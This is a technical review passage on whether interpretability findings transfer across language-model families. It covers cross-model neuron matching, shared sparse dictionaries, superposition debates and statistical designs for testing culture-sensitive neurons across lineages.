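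Models from different families usually have different tokenizers. One model might split "injera" into "inj" and "era" and another into "in" and "jera", so their activations can't be correlated token by token. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) solved this by cutting the text only where both tokenizers have a boundary. In this example, they would treat the whole word as one segment and average each neuron's activations over its tokens.

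They applied the method to Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 models with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, using about 10 million tokens of text. They counted two neurons as a match, which they call Rosetta Neurons, if each was the other's closest counterpart anywhere in the other model. This is the strongest evidence so far that single neurons can correspond across architectures.

The rule has no minimum correlation, so it accepts weaker matches than Gurnee and colleagues did. Between two seeds of Pythia-160M, it matched 3,156 of 36,864 neurons (8.6%), almost seven times the share Gurnee and colleagues found universal in the same model. Between Pythia-160M and the smallest GPT-2, which have the same number of neurons, it matched 2,672 (7.2%). Comparing models from different families therefore produced only about 15% fewer matches than comparing two seeds of the same model.

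These matches are very unlikely to be due to chance. Only 20 to 100 remained when Dravid and colleagues shuffled the text positions in one model. The shuffling meant the two models' inputs no longer lined up, but it kept each neuron's distribution of values the same. Switching off the 2,672 matched neurons in Pythia-160M damaged its predictions far more than switching off the same number of unmatched neurons from the same layers. This is a better control than the one Nandan and colleagues describe.

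A matched neuron can also be specialized. One neuron in Pythia-6.9B with a counterpart in OPT distinguished JavaScript from code in other languages almost perfectly, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.98. An unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09. If neurons for a programming language can match across models, neurons for cuisines or festivals might too.

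### Why rare subjects may match less well

Larger models have more matches, but these make up a smaller share of their neurons. Dravid and colleagues found that the number of matches grows roughly as $N^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of neurons and $\alpha$ is between 0.5 and 0.7. At $\alpha = 0.6$, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matches, so the share of neurons with a match falls by about 60%.

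Their explanation is that models can give a neuron largely to itself only for their most useful features. Suppose the usefulness of the feature ranked $r$ is proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$. Let $s_r$ be the feature's isolation, which is the variance it contributes to its best neuron divided by the variance from everything else. They assume that a network divides a limited amount of isolation among its features so as to

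$$\text{maximize } \sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm means that isolating a feature brings diminishing returns. At the optimum, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that has any, so $r^{-\beta}/(1+s_r)$ is constant. If $r_0$ is the rank at which isolation reaches zero, this gives

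$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad \text{for } r < r_0$$

The total isolation then grows as $r_0^{\beta}$. Since the total is proportional to $N$, both $r_0$ and the number of features isolated well enough to match grow as $N^{1/\beta}$. The observed exponents would correspond to a $\beta$ of about 1.4 to 2.

The same theory predicts how strongly the best neurons for a feature correlate in two models with isolations $s$ and $s'$:

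$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+1/s)(1+1/s')}}$$

With $\beta = 2$ and $r_0 = 10{,}000$, a feature ranked 2,000th in both models has an isolation of 24 and a predicted correlation of 0.96. A feature ranked 8,000th in both has an isolation of 0.56 and a predicted correlation of 0.36. If a feature for Ethiopian food ranked 2,000th in a model trained on broad multilingual data but 8,000th in one trained mainly on English, the predicted correlation would be 0.59.

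Nobody has measured where cultural features rank, and the theory assumes that the models learned from similar data. Still, the theory gives a reason to expect better matches for the United States than for Ethiopia, and between models with similar training data. The neurons that Dravid and colleagues matched shifted toward code and mathematics in larger Pythia models, as you would expect if less common subjects become isolated later. The researchers tested only models without post-training, so it is unclear how many matches would remain in the post-trained models that most culture studies use.

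Research on models' outputs suggests the same. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of small Pythia models that differed only in their seed. The models ended up agreeing fairly well on frequent words and function words such as "the", but much less on rare tokens and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. Most names of dishes and festivals are rare nouns. Larger models became more alike than smaller ones, but the largest in the study had only 410 million parameters.

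### What else could researchers match on?

Vision-language models may also divide the same image into different numbers of tokens, so aligning text is not enough. A simpler approach is to give each neuron one value per question, such as its average or highest activation. The CVQA questions that Zhao and colleagues used to select neurons would give each neuron a list of 5,178 values, whatever the tokenizer or image encoder. The highest activation would probably work better than the average, as in Yamamoto and colleagues' selector.

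Researchers can also match neurons by culture profile, meaning a neuron's firing probability for each of the 25 cultures. Profiles are easy to compare even when the models were tested on different questions. But two neurons can have the same profile for different reasons, for instance if one responds to Ethiopian bread and the other to Ethiopian churches.

Matching neurons by their ablation effects would come closer to comparing what they do. Researchers would switch off one neuron at a time and record how much the probability of the correct answer changes on each question. Two neurons would match if switching them off raised and lowered that probability on the same questions. For the roughly 5,300 neurons on one culture's list, this would take about 27 million runs per model. Gradient estimates would take much less computation but be less accurate. With either method, the effect of a single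 neuron may be too small to measure reliably.

The number of neurons in each model limits one-to-one matching, though it doesn't affect these calculations. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 530,432 neurons in its decoder and LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B has 458,752 (32 layers of 14,336), so at least 71,680 of Qwen's neurons can't have a one-to-one match in LLaVA.

### How good a match can chance produce?

Suppose you take the culture profile of one Qwen2.5-VL neuron and look for the most similar profile among LLaVA's 458,752 neurons. To see what chance alone would produce, assume that all the profiles are independent random numbers. For two lists of $n$ such numbers with correlation $r$, the quantity

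$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

is approximately normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. The best of 458,752 independent draws from a normal distribution is typically about 4.59 standard deviations above the mean, because about one draw in 458,752 is that high. With 25 cultures,

$$z \approx \frac{4.59}{\sqrt{22}} \approx 0.98, \qquad r = \tanh(0.98) \approx 0.75$$

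The approximation is slightly off for short lists, and the exact distribution gives 0.78. So even if no neuron in LLaVA were related to the Qwen neuron, the best match would have a correlation of roughly 0.75 to 0.8, and about 2,500 neurons would exceed 0.5. A correlation this high would be striking for a single pair chosen in advance, but it is not evidence of a match when it comes from a search this large.

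With the 5,178 separate questions, the same calculation gives

$$z \approx \frac{4.59}{\sqrt{5175}} \approx 0.064, \qquad r \approx 0.06$$

Across all 243 billion pairs of neurons in the two models, the highest correlation expected by chance would be only about 0.1. Matching on questions therefore makes it much easier to tell a real counterpart from a chance match, even though the profiles were calculated from the same questions.

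These figures depend on the independence assumption, which is false in several ways:

- Neighboring cultures get similar responses, so 25 cultures provide less information than 25 independent numbers. If they were worth only 15, the best chance match would rise to about 0.9.
- Neurons within a model also resemble one another. If LLaVA's were worth only a tenth of their number, the best profile match would fall to about 0.72, so this matters less.
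- Questions share images and topics. If the 5,178 questions were worth only 500, the best chance match would be about 0.2.
- Some neurons may respond strongly to a single question. Two neurons that happen to share that question correlate almost perfectly. If 1% of LLaVA's neurons were like this, you would expect roughly one of them to match a similar Qwen neuron by accident.

Dravid and colleagues' shuffling test handles most of this without a formula. For culture, researchers could shuffle the questions in one model, keeping questions about the same image together, and repeat the whole search many times. They could also shuffle only within each culture, which leaves every culture's average unchanged. A pair that still matches better than the shuffled pairs must respond to the same particular questions about a culture, not just to the same culture.

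Searching only among neurons already selected for Ethiopia would reduce the number of candidates but make the comparison partly circular. Suppose two neurons' profiles each have a peak for Ethiopia ten times as large as the typical noise for other cultures. The profiles would correlate at about 0.8 because of how the researchers chose the neurons, even if the neurons responded to completely different Ethiopian questions.

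### Sharing a dictionary of sparse features

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing earlier work by Paulo and Belrose, that sparse autoencoders can learn different features from the same data, and that most features differ even when only the seed changes. If two models' features fail to match, the autoencoders may therefore be the cause. Before comparing features between models, researchers should check how many recur when they train a second autoencoder on the same model.

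One way to avoid matching features between models is to train a single dictionary for several models, so that each feature has the same number in all of them. A crosscoder learns one list of features from the activations of all the models together, with a separate direction for each feature in each model. A universal sparse autoencoder uses the activations of one randomly chosen model to determine which features are active, and must reconstruct every model's activations from those features.

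Ognev and colleagues developed a version called SharedSAE and trained it on Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 models of about a billion parameters each. It uses stretches of text that end at the same point in all four tokenizers. Each model has its own encoder, which scores the features, and its own decoder, which rebuilds the activations. Half of the time, all four models' scores jointly determine which features are active, and the other half, those of one randomly chosen model do. Each model's features must also rebuild the other models' activations.

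The dictionary captured 80% of the variation in the activations on average when each model used it alone, compared with 83% for separate autoencoders, 76% for a universal sparse autoencoder and 57% for a crosscoder. Ognev and colleagues also report that SharedSAE's features correlated across models 1.8 times as strongly as features from separate autoencoders matched after training.

This shows that four model families can share one set of features with little loss, but not that they had the same features to begin with, because the training rewards agreement. An encoder can assemble an "Ethiopia" feature from hundreds of neurons in one model and three in another. The feature will look shared as long as the encoder can extract the information from each model's activations. A shared dictionary is therefore better evidence that models represent the same things than that they have the same units.

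Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, come closest to comparing culture-related features across model families, though they looked for differences instead of matches. They modified a crosscoder to isolate features found in only one of two models. They report a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B and in a DeepSeek model built on it, and one for American exceptionalism in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These features concern political attitudes more than knowledge of food or customs, but they suggest that some features tied to a country have no counterpart in another developer's model.

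### Are neurons the right units to match?

The case against matching individual neurons rests on superposition, the idea that networks spread each concept over many neurons and mix unrelated concepts in each one. Anthropic (2023) argued on this basis that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, citing a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A network could mix its concepts in many almost equally good ways, so two models would probably end up with different mixtures. Most neurons in one model would then have no counterpart in the other, even if both models represented exactly the same concepts.

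Several researchers challenged this view in late 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles and estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata cautions that these figures depend on how far you look into weak activations and on what counts as one job. The essay also reexamines the circuit that originally illustrated superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and finds that no later neuron reads the combination back out.

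Shone and Dunlap tested what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that models probably compress features in the residual stream, where space is scarcer, but that doing so in the neurons as well would create too much interference.

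*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) questions whether neurons give a simple picture of a model. Tigges and colleagues had found that removing the weakest 92.2% of one Qwen model's expert neuron activations on each token increased its loss (its prediction error) by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai applied the same limit on added loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. A concept that involves a handful of neurons in a small model might therefore involve many more in a large one.

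Dravid and colleagues' results also seem to conflict with Cammarata's. Matched neurons became more selective in larger models while unmatched ones stayed unselective, as you would expect if superposition left most neurons responding to several unrelated features. But their main measure of selectivity in language models was whether a neuron's output favors a small set of tokens. A neuron with a clear function other than promoting particular words would score low on this measure.

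The two sides are partly answering different questions, because a neuron can be easy to interpret without having a counterpart in another model. Cammarata trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the small ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for specific cars. Similarly, one language model could have a single neuron for East African food while another has separate neurons for injera, ugali and pilau. All four neurons would be easy to interpret, but none would have a good one-to-one match in the other model.

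Individual facts may be a poor target for matching. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. The answer "injera" might depend on neurons for bread, Ethiopia, fermentation and particular spellings, only some of which have counterparts in other models.

Neurons are easier to match when models share a pretrained base. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that fine-tuning reuses neuron functions from pretraining, which supports comparing neurons by index across such models. When models don't share a base, researchers could test whether a neuron lacks a match because the other model divides similar knowledge differently among its neurons. For example, they could use half of the CVQA images to choose a small group of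 LLaVA neurons that predicts a Qwen neuron's activations, then check the prediction on the other half. If three or four neurons were enough, the models would probably have similar knowledge divided differently. If it took hundreds, single neurons would be the wrong unit for comparing that piece of knowledge.

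## How to test whether a finding transfers to other models

A finding about culture-sensitive neurons transfers if it also holds in models other than those where it was discovered. Most studies so far have searched a few popular models and then described what the results had in common. That approach rarely produces a clear failure, because any two models nearly always have some similarity. A stricter test is to make a falsifiable prediction about new models.

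### Deciding in advance what would count as failure

The prediction should concern only one of the five claims about consistency, such as the claim that removing a culture's neurons mainly hurts answers about that culture. Before running a new model, researchers would fix the questions, the selector, the percentage of neurons to remove, the kind of ablation and the minimum size of the self-cross gap. They might count a model as a success if the gap is reliably larger than two percentage points in either direction, and as a failure if it is reliably smaller. One clear failure would refute the claim that every model depends on such neurons, though most models might still depend on them.

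Without these decisions, researchers can adjust the method for each model until the results agree. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) note in *CircuitKIT* that changing only the kind of ablation can reverse the ranking of methods for finding a model's important parts. Their software saves the settings in a file so that another team can repeat the analysis on a different model. Shared settings would have made the failed reproduction of CAPE's "pure" culture neurons easier to interpret.

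The prediction should also concern the effects of units rather than which units appear on a list. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which Pythia models copy a token from earlier in a sequence. They searched for the circuit separately in different ranges of token frequency, from common to rare, three times per range. The circuits differed between ranges and even between searches within the same range. But connections found in only one range also helped with the others, and in every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most ranges achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. If different lists can describe the same computation within one model, different lists from two models are weak evidence that the models work differently.

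### Related models are not independent cases

When the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of customs across societies in 1888, Francis Galton objected that societies that inherited a custom from a common ancestor, or copied it from their neighbors, are not separate pieces of evidence. If ten related societies all have the same two customs, their ancestors may have combined the two only once. This is now called Galton's problem.

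*Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022) describes the same problem in biology and linguistics. Researchers in all three fields first responded by choosing cases with little shared history. For example, the anthropologist George Murdock sorted about 1,200 peoples into roughly 200 groups of closely related cultures, so that a sample could include one culture from each group.

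Models can be related by descent and by borrowing, the two ways Galton described. They can share a backbone, and developers can train one model on another's outputs. The three models that Zhao and colleagues tested, for example, are closer to two independent cases than three.

Developers often don't document how their models are related, but researchers can partly reconstruct these relationships. *PhyloLM* (2024) infers a family tree from the text that models produce. It recovered the known ancestry of five models from the Mistral family, except for the position of the root. In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave 600 prompts to each of 305 models, converted the answers into vectors that represent their meaning, and built a tree from the distances between models. They report previously undocumented relationships. Choosing models from well-separated branches of such a tree would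 be a sensible start.

However, a tree built from outputs can make models look related when they are only similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 349 models on a public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Agreement was about seven points higher for models from the same company and about eight points higher for models with the same base architecture. But more accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures, so two models could look related just because both are accurate.

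Kim and colleagues also found two extreme cases on a second leaderboard. When a vision-language Llama model and a related text-only one both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, so studying both provides hardly more evidence than studying one. For a Google model and one from the company Writer, the figure was 99.9%, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

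Statistical corrections for relatedness have limited value. A common one gives each family its own baseline in a regression, but *Computational Typology* (2025) points out that this ignores the structure within families. Applied to models, it would treat Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 as no more closely related than Qwen2 and Qwen3. Methods that use a full family tree avoid this problem, but a handful of lineages provides little data for any correction.

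### How many lineages are enough?

Suppose a share $p$ of all lineages has some property, and researchers test $k$ independent lineages chosen at random. The chance that all $k$ have the property is $p^k$. If all of them do, the 95% lower bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance equals 5%:

$$p^k = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/k}$$

| Lineages tested, all successful | Lower bound on the share with the property |
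|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 29 | 0.90 |

Two successes out of two are thus compatible with the property being absent from 78% of lineages. Yamamoto and colleagues found that removing their culture-general neurons lowered accuracy on BLEnD in models from all five developers they studied. If the developers count as independent, the lower bound on the share of lineages with the property is 0.55. A single failure among the five would reduce that bound to 0.34.

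Developers are probably not fully independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a standard formula to estimate how many independent models a group is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Here $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between the errors of two models. When nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, this correlation was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that number above $1/\bar\phi$, or about 2.6. At that correlation, five lineages would be equivalent to about two independent ones, and the bound of 0.55 would fall to about 0.22.

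This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how strongly the properties of neurons correlate between lineages. The nearest evidence comes from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), which trained probes on the activations of 15 open-weight models to tell true statements from false ones. With one kind of probe, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, a drop of less than a third.

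Shared training data may explain part of the similarity that remains. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It suggests that one possible cause is that their developers all train on large parts of the public internet. Two models that learned about Ethiopia from the same web pages could develop similar neurons for that reason alone.

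The bound also assumes that the lineages are a random sample. Trott points out that they are not, because developers release models for particular research or commercial reasons. The result therefore applies at most to lineages like those already released. It might not hold for a model trained mainly on Amharic books, for example.

### Separating the backbone from the later training

Testing more model lineages would show how common a property is, but not what causes it. In the models Zhao and colleagues compared, backbone and supervision varied together. A crossed design would separate their effects by combining every backbone with every kind of supervision. With four backbones, two sets of image-text data (one mostly about a few Western countries and one from many cultures) and three random seeds for each combination, researchers would train 24 models.

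They could then describe the self-cross gap of each model as

$$G_{bsr} = \mu + B_b + S_s + I_{bs} + e_{bsr}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $B_b$ the effect of backbone $b$, $S_s$ the effect of supervision $s$, $I_{bs}$ the extra effect of that particular combination and $e_{bsr}$ the variation between seeds.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Different backbones, same supervision | Does the effect depend on the backbone? |
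| Same backbone, different supervision | Does later training create or remove the effect? |
| Difference between the two kinds of supervision, compared across backbones | Does broad training data help only some backbones? |
| Same backbone and supervision, different seeds | How much do results vary by chance? |

For example, suppose a Qwen model with broad data has a gap of five points and a Mistral model with narrow data has a gap of one point. If Qwen with narrow data also has a gap of five and Mistral with broad data has a gap of one, the difference comes from the backbone. If those two results are reversed, so that Qwen has a gap of one and Mistral has a gap of five, the difference comes from the data. If both gaps are one, the larger gap requires both a Qwen backbone and broad data.

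The 24 models would still come from only four lineages. If all 24 showed the effect, the lower bound on the share of lineages with it would be 0.47, the same as with one model per backbone.

Seeds probably matter more for culture than for many other subjects, since Fehlauer and colleagues found that models trained with different seeds differed on rare words. But the seeds in the crossed design would change only the later training. To vary the backbone's seed, researchers would have to repeat its pretraining, which is far more expensive.

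Existing models cover parts of this design. The Pythia suite has ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, all on the same data. These runs are better suited to rehearsing the method, since models this small probably encode too little about most cultures. Rivière and Trott (2025) used Pythia this way in *Start Making Sense(s)*, which studies how models distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words. They developed their procedure on the 14-million-parameter model, then repeated the analysis of its training on all of its seeds. Trott also recommends OLMo 2, an open model family, for this kind of work. The LLaVA team applied one recipe to several backbones, which comes close to a single column of the design.

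### Controls

The random masks used for comparison should remove as many neurons from each layer as the real mask does. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) show why in *Faithfulness to Refusal*. They used different selectors to rank the outputs of Llama-3.1-8B's weight matrices by importance, then removed the lowest-ranked 30%. A good selector should leave the model's perplexity low. With LRP, a selector that traces a prediction back through the network, perplexity was 830, but it was only 459 when they removed random outputs in the same proportions from each layer, so LRP's choice of individual outputs hadn't helped. With integrated gradients, perplexity was 98, compared with 1,301 for the matching random removal, so that selector's choices clearly mattered.

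Random masks should also match the real mask in the typical size of their neurons' activations, because removing neurons that are usually near zero changes little. If there is no real difference, the real mask has a 1 in 20 chance of doing more selective damage than all of 19 such random masks, and a 1 in 100 chance with 99 masks.

Testing transfer requires at least two selectors, or methods of choosing units, because a selector can give consistent results and still choose the wrong units. Eswar and colleagues found that ranking outputs by their average activation gave almost the same order with 8 text samples as with 128, but removing the lowest-ranked 30% raised perplexity to about 140,000. They also used LRP and integrated gradients to find outputs whose removal makes a model refuse harmful requests. Both methods worked, but they chose largely different outputs, and the one that worked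 better on Llama worked worse on Qwen. A researcher who used only one selector might conclude that a model family lacks units that the other would have found.

Li and Subramani (2026) found in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that the choice of selector could affect the resulting circuit more than the task did. At the level of attention heads and MLP blocks, two selectors' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard similarity of 0.23, while one selector's circuits for two different tasks had a similarity of 0.56.

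The ablation method needs a similar check. A neuron's activation on input $x$ is its average plus a deviation, $a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$. Setting the neuron to zero removes both parts, while mean ablation replaces the activation with $\mu$ and so removes only $\delta(x)$. If later layers rely on the neuron's constant contribution, zeroing it can do damage unrelated to culture. The average should come from questions about all cultures, because an average over questions about Ethiopia alone would leave much of the information about Ethiopia in place.

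The two methods can give different results. In *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, mean ablation lowered a benchmark score from about 60 to about 50 both for heads linked to reasoning and for a comparison set from the base model, so it hardly separated the two sets. But *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* found similar results with zero ablation, mean ablation and activations taken from a different prompt. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes a practical problem with calculating a separate average for each position in the prompt. Only the longest prompt reaches the last position, so the "average" there is just that prompt's own activation.

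A test for lost cultural knowledge also requires a model that could answer questions about the culture to begin with. With 100 four-option questions, a model needs at least 33 correct answers to beat guessing at the 5% level. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* included GPT-2 as an example of a model that couldn't do the study's reasoning tasks. Physical, social and formal reasoning used largely separate neurons in six capable models, but not in GPT-2. Because GPT-2 couldn't do the tasks, its result doesn't count as a failed replication. The same applies to a model that can't answer questions about Ethiopia.

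Finally, researchers should select neurons on some topics and test them on others, as Yamamoto and colleagues did. Li and Subramani found that neurons important for at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the important neurons for a typical example. A set of "Ethiopia neurons" might likewise consist of neurons for particular dishes. Changing the wording of the questions is another check. When Rivière and Trott moved the word that reveals an ambiguous word's meaning or changed its part of speech, the attention heads they had found in the smallest Pythia model were much less robust than some of those in the 410-million-parameter model.

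### Telling no effect from too little data

A gap that doesn't differ significantly from zero may mean there is no effect or that the test was too small to find one. An equivalence test distinguishes these cases. Researchers choose the smallest effect that would matter, called the margin, and test whether the true effect is smaller than that in both directions. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin.

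Zhao and colleagues' ConAct results illustrate this with a margin of two points. The intervals below use the approximate standard errors calculated earlier, which treat questions as independent. Positive numbers mean more damage to the target culture.

| Model | Gap | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 4.9 | 3.9 to 5.9 | Effect larger than the margin |
| Pangea | 3.6 | 2.6 to 4.6 | Effect larger than the margin |
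| LLaVA | 0.8 | −0.1 to 1.6 | Effect smaller than the margin |

If the smallest effect that matters (the margin) is two points, LLaVA's data rule out an effect that large for this selector and mask size. With a one-point margin, the result would be inconclusive. Researchers must therefore choose the margin before they see the results, which wasn't done in this example.

They can also calculate how many questions they need. Let $f$ be the share of answers that the mask changes and $m$ the margin, both as fractions. For an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence when the true effect is zero, the standard error must be at most $m/2.93$, where 2.93 is the sum of the normal cutoffs 1.645 (for the 5% level) and 1.28 (for 80% power). With $N$ questions spread evenly over the cultures, the standard error is about $\sqrt{f/N}$, so

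$$N \approx f\left(\frac{2.93}{m}\right)^2$$

If the mask changes 10% of answers, a two-point margin requires about 2,150 questions and a one-point margin about 8,600. Split evenly over 25 cultures, that is 86 or 343 questions per culture. If pairs of questions share an image, researchers may need up to twice as many. Testing Ethiopia alone would require about 2,150 questions about Ethiopia for a two-point margin, or about 340 for a five-point margin. Most benchmarks have far fewer questions per country, so conclusions about single cultures will usually require larger benchmarks.

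Bayat Makou and colleagues reported the smallest difference that their test had an 80% chance of detecting, which was 0.013 to 0.026 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. As a positive control, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules that relied on different components, and confirmed that their method detected the difference. To run a similar control for culture, researchers could teach a model facts about an invented country while updating only a known set of neurons, then check that the selector finds those neurons.

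Adding more questions can't make up for testing too few lineages. If the true gap varies between lineages with a standard deviation of two points, an average over five lineages has a standard error of about 0.9 points even with unlimited questions.

### What agreement and disagreement would establish

| Result | What it supports | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The effect appears in every lineage with both selectors | Similar lineages commonly depend on such neurons | Shared web data or the benchmark |
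| The effect appears in every lineage, but with only one selector | Little about the models until other checks confirm it | The selector's own preferences |
| Lineages differ with one selector but agree with the other | One selector suits some models poorly | Chance, if the differences are small |
| A lineage that knows the cultures shows no effect with either selector | The finding does not transfer to that lineage | Knowledge spread over many neurons or located elsewhere |
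| The interval crosses the margin | Nothing yet | Too few questions |

Agreement is easy to overrate because methods can make the same mistake in several models. If a procedure wrongly reports an effect with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ in two models, and these errors have a correlation of $\rho$, then both results are wrong with probability

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Gorbett and colleagues use this formula for cases where two models accept the same false statement. Suppose the procedure gives a false positive 20% of the time in each model. Both models would give one 4% of the time if the errors were independent, but 8.2% of the time with the correlation of 0.26 that they found across families. Using two models from the same family, with a correlation of 0.36, would raise this only to 9.8%. Making the procedure more accurate would help more than choosing less similar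 models. With a 5% error rate, two models from different families would both give a false positive only about 1.5% of the time.

When models agree, shared training data is the hardest explanation to rule out. Testing another backbone doesn't help if it learned from the same web pages. Researchers would need models pretrained on different text, such as one with most Ethiopian material removed and another with extra. If the neurons and their effect changed with the amount of Ethiopian material, the data would explain at least part of the agreement. The neurons would still be real, but their consistency across models would depend on what developers train on.

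### Which findings should transfer at all?

Trott argues that researchers should expect only some findings to generalize. His best candidates are mechanisms closely tied to the tokens that models process and to the task of predicting the next one. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help predict that whatever followed it will come next again, fit this description because they are useful on almost any text and researchers defined them by what they do with tokens, not by a human category.

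Country labels are human categories, and knowing about Ethiopian bread helps predict only a tiny share of the text on the web. This suggests that culture-sensitive neurons, such as a set that responds to Ethiopia, are less likely to transfer than a general mechanism for looking up facts about a named place. But the argument isn't decisive, since the JavaScript neuron that Dravid and colleagues matched across model families also responds to a human category. How common a subject is in the training data may matter more than whether the category is a human one.

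Trott also answers the objection that interpretability might only need to explain individual models, in which case transfer wouldn't matter. He replies that many researchers are looking for mechanisms common to all models. Another objection is that random seeds and training checkpoints are unavailable for most models. He agrees and thinks this makes generalization hard to study, but that it is still important and many questions don't require seeds or checkpoints.

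The most practical objection is that automated tools could soon analyze every new model from scratch, making it unnecessary to generalize from old ones. Trott answers that researchers would still need a theory to describe how models are alike and to make sense of the results. For culture neurons, the more immediate problem is that an automated tool would still rely on a selector, and a selector that works on Qwen may not work on Mistral. Its developers would have to test the tool across lineages before anyone could trust its results on a new lineage.
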